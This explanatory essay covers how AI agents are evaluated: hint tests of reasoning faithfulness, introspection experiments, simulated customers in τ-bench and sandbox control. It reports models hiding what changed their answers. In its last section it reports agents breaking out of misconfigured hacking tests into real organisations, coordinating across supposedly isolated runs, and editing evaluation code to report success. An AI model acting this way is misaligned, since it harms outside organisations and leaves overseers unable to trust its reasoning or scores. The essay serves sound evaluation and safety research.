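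This reply works only where the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, inserted mistakes into, and reworded the reasoning of Claude models to see whether their answers changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. When an answer stayed the same despite missing steps or inserted mistakes, the written reasoning had probably not produced it.

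Suppose the airline allows refunds within 24 hours of purchase, and the agent writes that the traveller bought her ticket last week. An evaluator can change "last week" to "this morning" in the reasoning and let the run continue. If the agent then issues the refund, the sentence affected its decision. If it still refuses, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may have taken the date from the reservation record, which still has the original date. Changing the record as well would test the effect of the date, but not of the written sentence on its own.

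A chain of thought can be incomplete even when the model needs the text. The agent might use the date it wrote down and also be influenced by the traveller's remark that she flies with the airline every month, without mentioning that remark.

### How a hint test works

Researchers look for omissions like this by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice chemistry question with B. The evaluator asks the question again and adds that a Stanford professor of chemistry believes the answer is D, which is wrong. If the model now answers D, the evaluator reads its reasoning and counts it as faithful if it refers to the professor's opinion as a reason for choosing D, or unfaithful if it gives only a chemical argument. The evaluator leaves out runs in which the model stays with B or moves to C, since they don't show the hint working.

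Young ran this test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, using 498 questions with each of five kinds of written hint, for a total of 29,880 hinted runs. In 10,276 of them (34%), the model changed its answer to the hinted option. An LLM judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these, a faithfulness rate of 69.7%. In the other 3,115, about 10% of all hinted runs, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

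Young also tried a sixth hint, which contained no text and moved the target answer to the first position in the list. It changed only 186 answers in 5,976 runs. Of the six hints, it is the closest to the test in which shoppers preferred the right-most stockings, but he left it out of the faithfulness rates because his classifiers could not score it properly.

Those 186 cases also suggest a problem with the other five hints. A nearly undecided model may switch answers when anything in the prompt changes, and it will sometimes land on the hinted option by chance. If 3% of runs switch this way, they could account for more than a quarter of the 650 changes that Young attributes to his weakest written hint. The test would count most of these switches as unfaithful, even though the hint did not cause them and the model had nothing to acknowledge.

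### What hint tests have found

The method goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues put suggested answers into prompts, or arranged example questions so that the correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the suggestions or patterns. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced the six kinds of hint that Young later adapted. They found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

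Young's models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. The kind of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the method of scoring:

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to one Claude judge | Acknowledged, according to word search plus three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
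| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last two columns cover the same cases. The word search accepts reasoning that contains a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sends only the rest to a panel of three LLM judges. The Claude judge decides whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. Reasoning that notes the professor's opinion and then argues for D from the chemistry can pass the word search and fail with the Claude judge. Nearly all the models' reasoning in the professor-hint cases mentioned the professor in some way, and the dispute is over whether a mention is enough.

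The models' relative ranking changes between the two methods, although Young describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the word search but seventh under the Claude judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to show which method is more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in his test, nearly twice the rate found in 2025. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge. The tests show that models often leave out something that changed their answers, but the measured rate varies too much with the test and scoring method for a single percentage to be quoted as a property of a model.

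Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The difference between the reasoning and the final reply was larger still. On a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts and 28.6% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its replies. Young calls this suppression, but he had instructed the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that does only that wouldn't mention the hint. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who reads only the airline agent's messages to the traveller will miss much of what its reasoning would have shown.

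In two model families that Young tested, the newer model acknowledged hints more often than the older one. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model's reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model that fails a hint test may still have reported other facts that it used, just as a shopper thinking aloud while choosing stockings may report some of what influenced the choice without mentioning the stockings' position. The failure matters most to someone who wants to rule out an influence, because a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is poor evidence that the hint had no effect.

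### Opposite answers from similar reasoning

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied conflicts between a document and what a model had learned in training. The study tested eight models on 200 factual questions. Each question came with a document containing a plausible wrong answer, and the model was asked to reason step by step, rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answer.

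He compared two versions of the prompt for the 100 questions about the most obscure subjects. In one, the model answered first, and the user then presented the document as a source they had found. In the other, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model followed the document in one version and resisted it in the other.

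Jeripity Venkata then removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the two pieces of reasoning and measured how similar they were, using a score that is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. Pairs for opposite answers scored 0.784 on average, pairs for the same answer 0.817, and pairs about unrelated questions 0.140. He concludes that most of the text displays what the model knows about the subject, which stays much the same whichever answer follows.

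His main example is Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer whom the document calls a politician. In both versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki discovered comets and taught the guitar. When it followed the document, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. When it resisted, it wrote that the claim didn't fit what it knew.

These additions are the reasons for the two answers, and they differ. They barely affect a similarity score because the paragraph is mostly about comets, and removing the phrases about sources makes the two texts look even more alike. The study is good evidence that an evaluator can't infer the answer from the facts a model recites, but much weaker evidence for Jeripity Venkata's view that the argument is the wrong thing to read. With GPT-4o, the reasoning changed reliably with the answer. It cited definite facts in one version and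 included a statement in the other that the model had no specific knowledge.

He recommends that monitors watch the confidence ratings instead. On the obscure questions, models with lower confidence were more likely to follow the document, and confidence was higher when the model had known the fact beforehand. But the correlation between confidence and prior knowledge was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Claude's ratings for Seki were 4 both times. Ratings with such a weak correlation may be useful over thousands of runs, but they are almost no help in judging one refund request.

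### Reporting information and explaining a cause

When the airline's agent writes that the ticket is a basic fare, an evaluator can check this against the reservation record. But when the agent writes that it is refusing because of the fare, it is making a claim about cause, which could be false even if the agent is right about the fare.

Šekrst and Geld draw this distinction, drawing on Ericsson and Simon, in a critique of natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into English. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

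Suppose the description reads that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the description could identify the state correctly and score just as well even if the part about softening bad news were false or missing.

Šekrst and Geld see the same weakness in chain of thought. Developers train a model to write reasoning that leads to good answers, but a good answer doesn't require an accurate account of how the model reached it. Their argument shows that a high score on the task is no evidence that such accounts are right, though it doesn't show that they are usually wrong.

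Testing a causal claim requires an intervention, like the swap of Texas for California. The airline's evaluator can do a simple one without access to the model's internals by repeating the request and changing only the fare, to a refundable one.

### Asking an agent why it acted

If the evaluator waits until the run is over to ask the agent why it refused, the answer is something like a retrospective report. A traveller who watches a replay of her session can also draw on her memory of it, but an agent questioned in a new conversation has only the transcript, like any other reader. If the question comes in the same conversation, the agent may also be able to use stored results of its earlier computation, though researchers disagree about how much it can get from them.

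Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and reported reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. It was most plausibly imitating how human writers talk about their work.

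An agent can also explain something it never did. In an experiment on people by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. An evaluator can create the same situation for an agent simply by editing the transcript. Jeripity Venkata routinely inserted earlier answers into the conversation as though the model had just given them, and in Young's test, a false statement about what the model had answered before changed hundreds of answers.

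Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The elephant story does not meet this definition. In their example of a report that does, they set Gemini 1.0 Pro to a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, and asked it whether the temperature was high or low. The model's answer described its earlier responses as consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that the temperature was low.

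Anyone who read the same responses could have made the same guess, so the model's guess doesn't establish privileged access, which is the ability to find out something about itself that a reader of its text cannot. Researchers test for this by changing something inside the model that leaves no trace in the text, then asking the model about it.

### Can a model detect changes inside itself?

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models during some runs but not others, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Without the unaltered runs, a model that always answers yes would appear to detect every alteration.

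None of the models did better than chance at detecting whether Ferrara had altered a run. He measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than an untouched one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models got 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. The internal activations of two models did contain the information, since a simple statistical classifier could use them to detect whether he had intervened, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75%. A model that Ferrara had trained specifically to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 untouched ones, so the test could detect the ability where it existed.

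One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but with lower confidence when Ferrara had altered the computation. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647. Jeripity Venkata also found a weak signal in confidence ratings, but neither result would let an evaluator judge a single report.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a more positive result from a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They added an internal signal for a concept, such as love or death, while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They fixed the words of that exchange in advance, so the model couldn't infer the concept from anything it had written. Then they removed the signal and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept.

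When asked whether a concept had been injected, with no further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. These figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might be able to detect an injection. The signal was much stronger in the model's intermediate layers and faded in the last two or three layers before the output. The model could also often pick the right concept from a list of nine, although it never identified cats or bread.

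The prompt had strange effects that make the result harder to interpret. The model did best on a vaguely worded question when the researchers added meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and in several conditions this shift was larger than the one for questions about introspection. The model's success at naming concepts is better evidence, since random disturbance wouldn't lead it to name the right one.

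The two studies don't contradict each other outright, since Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues needed a larger model and a favourable prompt. In both, the model contained information about the change, but its answers mostly didn't reflect it. An evaluator who asks an agent about its own workings and gets "no" has therefore learned little, and the answer might change with the wording of the question.

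A model's reports about itself can also lag behind its behaviour. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The researchers never trained the model to state these preferences, but they later asked it to and compared its statements with the preferences its choices revealed.

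Partway through training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of itself correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the first correlation was 0.92 and the second was 0.83. An evaluator who had seen only the choices could not have predicted that the model's self-descriptions would become so much more accurate.

Atkinson and colleagues also ask whether a report is accurate because it comes from the process it describes. An agent might correctly state that it follows the refund policy only because it has learned that airline agents usually do. To tell these cases apart, they compared which parts of the model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. This is promising evidence that self-reports can come from the process they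 describe, but the preferences tested were artificial and fit a simple formula, and none of the smaller models trained in the ordinary way learned to report them well.

### Model-written and student think-alouds

Even when a model's reasoning is sound, it doesn't read much like a person thinking. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared the two using 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to continue as a novice thinking aloud. In a second condition, they also gave it the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

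The model's remarks were longer and more elaborate than the students', and they followed more smoothly from what came before. After a student said "Two atoms", the model said it would lay everything out step by step, then worked through the whole problem. After another said "Let's get the second hint", it again produced a complete solution. The additional information made its remarks even more coherent but only slightly closer to what the students said next. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, this style resembles explaining to a listener.

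GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. Its estimates of the probability that a student would get the next step right averaged 69% with little context and 83% with more, but the students succeeded about 36% of the time. When Borchers and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead, the model predicted success in 42% and 56% of cases, respectively, so the amount of overconfidence depended heavily on the question's format. In either format, it predicted which steps a student would get right barely better than chance.

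Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn from experts' polished solutions and lack the memory limits that make people pause and break off. A second, smaller model showed the same pattern. But they deliberately kept the instructions minimal, and the data come from ten students in one subject, so better prompts or training on real recordings might make the models sound more like students. The comparison also concerns a model playing a student, not the reasoning a model writes for its own use. The difference is serious for anyone trying to improve the tutoring software, because the request for a second hint shows where a student got stuck, and the model's version of that moment contains no difficulty.

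## Session set-ups, and the people or programs that stand in for others

When setting up a session, the evaluator decides where it takes place, who is present, what to record, who may intervene and whether to use a stand-in. In many tests of agents, a program stands in for a person, as when GPT-4.1 played a chemistry student. For decades, evaluators have also done the reverse and had a hidden person play a machine.

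### Four common set-ups

| Choice | Usability laboratory | Moderated remote session | Unmoderated remote session | Agent sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it takes place | A room the evaluator has equipped | Wherever the participant is, over a video call | Wherever and whenever the participant likes | An isolated computing environment |
| Who is present | Participant and facilitator, often with observers behind a one-way mirror | Participant and facilitator on the call | Participant only | The agent, sometimes with a simulated user |
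| What is real | The person and usually the product, but not her need for it | The same, plus her own computer and connection | The same as in a moderated remote session | The agent; the rest may be imitation |
| What the recording captures | Screen, voice, face, hands | Screen, voice, and face if her camera is on | Clicks, typing, times, survey answers | Messages, tool calls, tool results, changes to the environment |
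| Who may intervene | The facilitator, in person | The facilitator, by voice | Nobody | Automatic limits, or a person who is watching live |

A facilitator in a laboratory can see things that logs don't record. If the traveller with the refund form stops typing to search her handbag for a booking number, the facilitator knows that the form didn't cause the pause. Over a video call, the facilitator may not see the handbag, but the traveller is using her own old laptop, and its small screen may be what gives real customers trouble. In an unmoderated session, she has only written instructions. Hundreds of people can take part in the same afternoon, but nobody will notice if one of them misreads the task or is watching television.

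In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had real people play the customer in τ-bench in unmoderated sessions. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants read a customer's role in a side panel, chatted with the agent as that customer, typed a command to finish, and filled in a survey.

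No facilitator was present, so the researchers had to remove poor sessions afterwards. One of them read 51 conversations and rejected 11 because of the role-playing or the survey answers. An LLM judge then screened the whole collection. When tested on the same 51 conversations, it accepted 34 of the 40 that the researcher had accepted and two of the 11 that the researcher had rejected. Its instructions were to mark people down for straying from their role or inventing facts, so it may have removed some who were merely confused, as real customers sometimes are.

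Even when a sandbox logs every message and tool call, the evaluator may not know exactly what instructions the agent received and may have to work them out afterwards. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that provides the model.

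Sandboxes also intervene in runs, without a person's involvement. Most stop a run when it reaches a limit on time, steps or cost, and they may not record the early stop as a laboratory facilitator would. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that when time limits cut runs short, small gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy. If the airline's agent would have correctly refused the refund on its thirty-first step, a 30-step limit turns that success into a failure.

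### A hidden person who plays the machine

In a Wizard-of-Oz session, the participant uses what appears to be a working program while a hidden person, the wizard, produces some or all of its responses. In the 1960s, the design researcher Nigel Cross studied how people would use computer-aided design by giving them a console connected to a human operator over closed-circuit television. Around 1975, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Xerox's Palo Alto research centre used similar arrangements to study how people typed requests to a computer. John F. Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, coined the name later, in about 1980.

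An airline that wanted to know how travellers would talk to an automated refund line, before building one, could run such a session as follows:

1. The designers decide what the finished system will be able to do and turn this into rules for the wizard. The rules list the requests the wizard may accept, the reply to each, and what to say to anything else.
2. The evaluator gives the traveller a task and a telephone, and tells her that she will be speaking to an automated service.
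3. She makes her request. The wizard, in another room, finds the rule that fits and sends the reply through a synthetic voice. In a more limited version, the wizard only types her words into a real program, and so replaces the speech recogniser and nothing else.
4. The recording keeps her words, the wizard's choices and the time of each.
5. Programmers write code to handle the requests that came up. In the next session the code deals with those, and the wizard deals with the rest.
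6. The evaluator tells the traveller afterwards that a person was answering.

Kelley used this method to develop a program that kept a calendar and accepted typed English. At first he wrote every response and looked up every entry himself. He then gradually replaced his own part with code that could process everything earlier participants had typed. After 16 trials, new participants were adding few new words or constructions, and the program recognised between 86% and 97% of what people typed, depending on the measure. The approach worked with so few people because the subject was narrow and there are a limited number of ways to ask about appointments. The results therefore provide little evidence about programs that have to discuss any subject.

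The session is valid only if the wizard, the person standing in for the future system, can imitate it, including its limitations. A person can't search 2,000 reservations in a second, so travellers may give up over delays that the real system wouldn't have. A person also understands more than the system would. If a traveller says "oh, wonderful" when she hears the cancellation fee, the wizard will recognise the sarcasm, and the airline will learn how travellers talk to a perceptive clerk instead of to the system. Some evaluators might deal with this by giving the wizard a garbled transcript instead of her voice.

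The wizard must also follow fixed rules. Otherwise, two travellers who make the same request may get different answers because one of them sounded nicer, and the evaluator can't tell whether the system or the wizard caused a difference in their behaviour. The evaluator can check for consistency by having a second wizard answer the same recorded requests and counting how often the two wizards choose the same reply.

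Some evaluators tell the participant beforehand that a person, the "wizard", is playing the machine. She may then speak as she would to a person, but the airline wants to know how she speaks to a machine. If she doesn't know about the wizard, she may disclose things she wouldn't tell a stranger, such as the illness that made her cancel. Deceiving her seems defensible if she has agreed to be recorded, the task doesn't call for private information, and she can have the recording deleted once she learns that a person was listening. An evaluator who can't meet those conditions should tell her about the wizard at the start, even if her speech is less natural as a result.

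### A program that plays the customer

In τ-bench, a real agent serves a simulated customer. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the hidden instructions describe a customer named Mia Li, who is concise and wants to change the destination of her latest booking from Los Angeles to San Francisco, flying on the same day. If the agent can't change the booking, she wants to cancel it and rebook.

The agent has a policy that Mia, the customer, can't see. It forbids changing basic economy tickets or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. When Mia asks for the change, the agent looks up her reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked at 18:00 on 14 May. In the scenario it is now 15:00 on 15 May, 21 hours later, so the agent should refuse the change but agree when she asks to cancel and rebook. A check of the final database then shows whether the old booking is cancelled and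 the right new one exists.

The simulated customer has to read each reply and respond to it, which a fixed list of messages couldn't do. Mia should ask for a cancellation only after the agent has refused the change, so if the agent wrongly makes the change, she never makes the second request. Liang Chen (2026) notes in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that the model playing the customer has instructions to reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and write a stop marker once it has met its goal.

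The simulated customer doesn't always follow its instructions. *AURA* (2025) examined 50 airline conversations and found that the customer departed from its instructions in 11, for example by leaving out details or contradicting its assigned goal. Not every departure made the agent fail. In *τ²-Bench*, a successor to the original test, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of retail conversations, including critical errors in 12%. Kirgis and colleagues also found such errors when they audited the airline tasks. If the simulated Mia doesn't ask for the rebooking, the database will be wrong and the agent will be blamed.

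Barres and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the simulated customer an imitation phone, with 30 functions for reading or changing its settings. In their telecom tasks, the customer's mobile data has stopped working. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer model checks the phone instead of making up an answer. Errors fell to 16% of conversations, with critical errors in 6%. The tasks and the customer's instructions also differed from the retail ones, so the phone may not account for the whole improvement.

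The phone also makes it possible to separate the skill of solving a problem from the skill of guiding a customer through the solution. Barres and colleagues ran the same tasks with the agent controlling everything, including the phone, and then with the agent talking the customer through the steps. Success fell by around 20% in the second arrangement. An agent may correctly identify that airplane mode should be switched off and still fail to get the customer to do it.

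### How far simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had human participants and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent each time. Like most of the simulated customers, GPT-4o was wordier and more polite than the people.

| Share of the customer's messages that... | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
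| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| change approach, as in "let's try my email instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The last column shows similarity, calculated from these averages with the study's formula. If H is the human figure and M is the model's, similarity is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), which gives 100 when the two are equal. For short messages, similarity is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7.

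Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined many such comparisons with measures of task success and survey answers into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The index compares averages, so a simulator could score high without resembling any individual customer.

These differences affected the agent in one pair of conversations, in which a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", hit an authentication error, tried a username and later couldn't identify the order. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o supplied the details in full sentences and finished in three.

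The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The rate was lower with four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or to sound human, but that doesn't necessarily mean those models were more lifelike. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think the rate was lower because the models were bad at following their instructions.

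Telling the simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was prompted to reveal information slowly, vary its tone and get annoyed at mistakes. The polite share of its messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, used even more dashes than before, and showed less emotion. Its overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

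In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested whether it matters which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers use different simulated customers, a nine-point difference in their reported success rates may have nothing to do with their agents.

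The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks, three for each level of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had passed in all five. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Averaged over all the levels, its success rates with the simulator and with American participants differed by 15.1 percentage points.

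Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make hard tasks look harder and moderate ones look easier. Their design exaggerates the first effect. A task that an agent fails five times out of five is probably hard, but the agent was probably also unlucky, so it would tend to do better in new runs even with the same simulator. The average success rates were fairly close, at 50% with simulators, a figure fixed by how the tasks were selected, and 45.2% with Americans. This gap is much smaller than the one Zhou, Sun and colleagues found with the most accommodating simulators, although the agents and tasks also differed.

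The overall average hides a larger difference between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but the second rate comes from only 22 people. An airline that tested its agent only on the standard simulated customer could not detect such a gap.

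The conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. With simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. Part of this difference may come from role-playing, because a participant working through somebody else's problem may overlook a detail in the instructions that a real customer would be unlikely to forget.

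### When a real customer would give up

Role-players also have to adopt the goals in their instructions. Researchers set the participants' goals in both studies, so neither study could show whether simulated customers lose interest as real ones do. Liang Chen avoided this limitation by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

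He gave a language model each conversation up to a certain point, along with facts about the customer, and asked it to write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real message and the simulated one on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Because both messages followed the same conversation, the difference between their ratings couldn't come from what the agent had said earlier.

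The simulated messages were on average 0.09 points closer to a purchase than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 points closer for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers. Simulated non-buyers weighed up the offer in 40.1% of their messages, compared with 21.9% for real ones, who tended to say they were busy and then stop replying.

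Even a perfect simulator would probably show a gap between buyers and non-buyers, which Chen treats as the main sign of failure. A customer who is about to walk away may know she has lost interest before the conversation shows it. The simulator has only the conversation and her profile, so it can at best predict what customers in her position usually say. That prediction will overstate the interest of customers who are about to leave and understate the interest of those about to pay.

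This may explain a result that Chen found surprising. When he told the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested, its average error fell to a fifth of what it had been, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. He concludes that better prompting can't fix the problem. One would also expect this result if the new prompt made the simulator more accurate on average but it still couldn't predict who would leave. The stronger evidence is that, with the ordinary prompt, the simulated customers were too keen in both groups. That evidence comes from one company's customers, and a language model did the labelling.

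The finding matters most to the airline if its agent has to persuade people, for instance to take a voucher instead of a refund. After a sales pitch, Chen's simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real customers 45% of the time, so an agent developed against the simulated ones could learn that pressure works.

### Can evaluators test the simulator itself?

An evaluator with no human sessions for comparison might rely on published scores for how realistic a simulator is. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such scores by deliberately adding faults to simulators. They took real sessions in which people and agents had built things such as web apps, and had a simulator replay the user's part with a new agent. They then repeated each replay with one of ten faults, such as having a different goal, stopping too early,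 approving broken work or favouring one particular agent.

A scoring method detected a fault if at least one of its measures was reliably lower for the damaged simulator. Three existing methods each detected five or six of the ten faults. None detected the simulated user's favouring of one agent, although that fault changed the agents' ranking. The methods' combined scores were even higher for simulated users that approved broken work than for the undamaged versions, perhaps because a user who says that everything is fine can sound natural.

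Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' new measures detect all ten faults. They designed the measures and chose the faults themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a test on faults someone else planted. They also compared six intact simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that most closely followed real users' goals and habits.

That result suggests that an evaluator should choose a simulator to suit the question. To learn which of two agents handles refunds better, the airline needs the same agent to do better with simulated customers as with real ones, and the exact success rates matter less. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites Li and Ji for a similar argument, that researchers should judge simulations by effects. To predict how many travellers will get the right outcome, however, the airline needs accurate success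 rates, and the studies with human participants give little reason to trust the simulated ones.

### What repeatability costs

Simulated customers are popular because people are expensive and never repeat a session exactly. Seshadri and colleagues expected four retail tasks to take a participant 35 to 40 minutes. At that pace, one person would need about 18 hours to complete all 115 tasks, while a simulator can run them overnight. The person would also have to start again whenever the developers changed the agent.

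Even with the same agent and simulator, success rates in that study varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.5 points. A simulator can also become unavailable. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but its developer had retired it in October 2025. Anyone who wants to repeat a test years later needs a simulator whose weights they can store.

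Developers can make simulated customers more demanding while still controlling them. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has added a voice version whose simulated callers interrupt, speak with an accent, call from noisy cafés and have adjustable levels of patience. The best text agents that don't write out their reasoning complete about 54% of tasks. Voice agents from three providers completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. The difference shows how much a score can depend on conditions that a text chat leaves out.

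Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise in which evaluators use simulated customers to compare many agents, then have people play the customers in a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks, and publish whether the ranking stays the same. For the airline, these people should include travellers who don't write like the simulator and, if possible, some who really want their money back.

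### Control when the agent has tools

An agent can affect anything its tools can reach, while a person in a usability laboratory can do little harm outside the room. In τ-bench, the tools change only an imitation database, so a forbidden refund costs no one any money. Tests of hacking ability need more powerful tools, and in 2026 such tests by two companies reached real organisations.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

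Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack. METR examined the records and reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

In both companies' tests, the set-up let the agents reach real systems. In a controlled session, the sandbox has to make everything but the practice targets unreachable. A written instruction to attack only those targets isn't enough, because the evaluator is often testing whether the agent follows instructions. Evaluators can check the sandbox before the session by trying to reach outside systems from within it, and they need to check again whenever somebody changes the configuration.

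OpenAI's agents could also reach one another. This was a safety failure, and it would have spoiled the measurement even if nothing had left the sandbox. An evaluator who starts 1,200 separate runs expects each to give independent evidence about what the agent does. Once the agents can exchange files, one agent's discovery may determine what hundreds of others do, making the runs closer to a single large session.

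The companies were also slow to find out. Anthropic's disclosure came about three months after the earliest of the evaluations. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A facilitator in a laboratory can stop a session as soon as something goes wrong. In a sandbox with powerful tools, a person or program likewise has to watch the run as it happens and be able to end it. The records and scoring should also be out of the agent's reach, since Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

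The three organisations and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. Participants in a Wizard-of-Oz session at least know that they are in a study, even if they don't know who is answering them. An imitation network avoids involving outsiders, but an agent may behave differently on it than on a real one, just as it may with a simulated customer. For hacking tests the loss of realism is worth accepting, because testing on real networks puts the risk on people who get nothing from the test.

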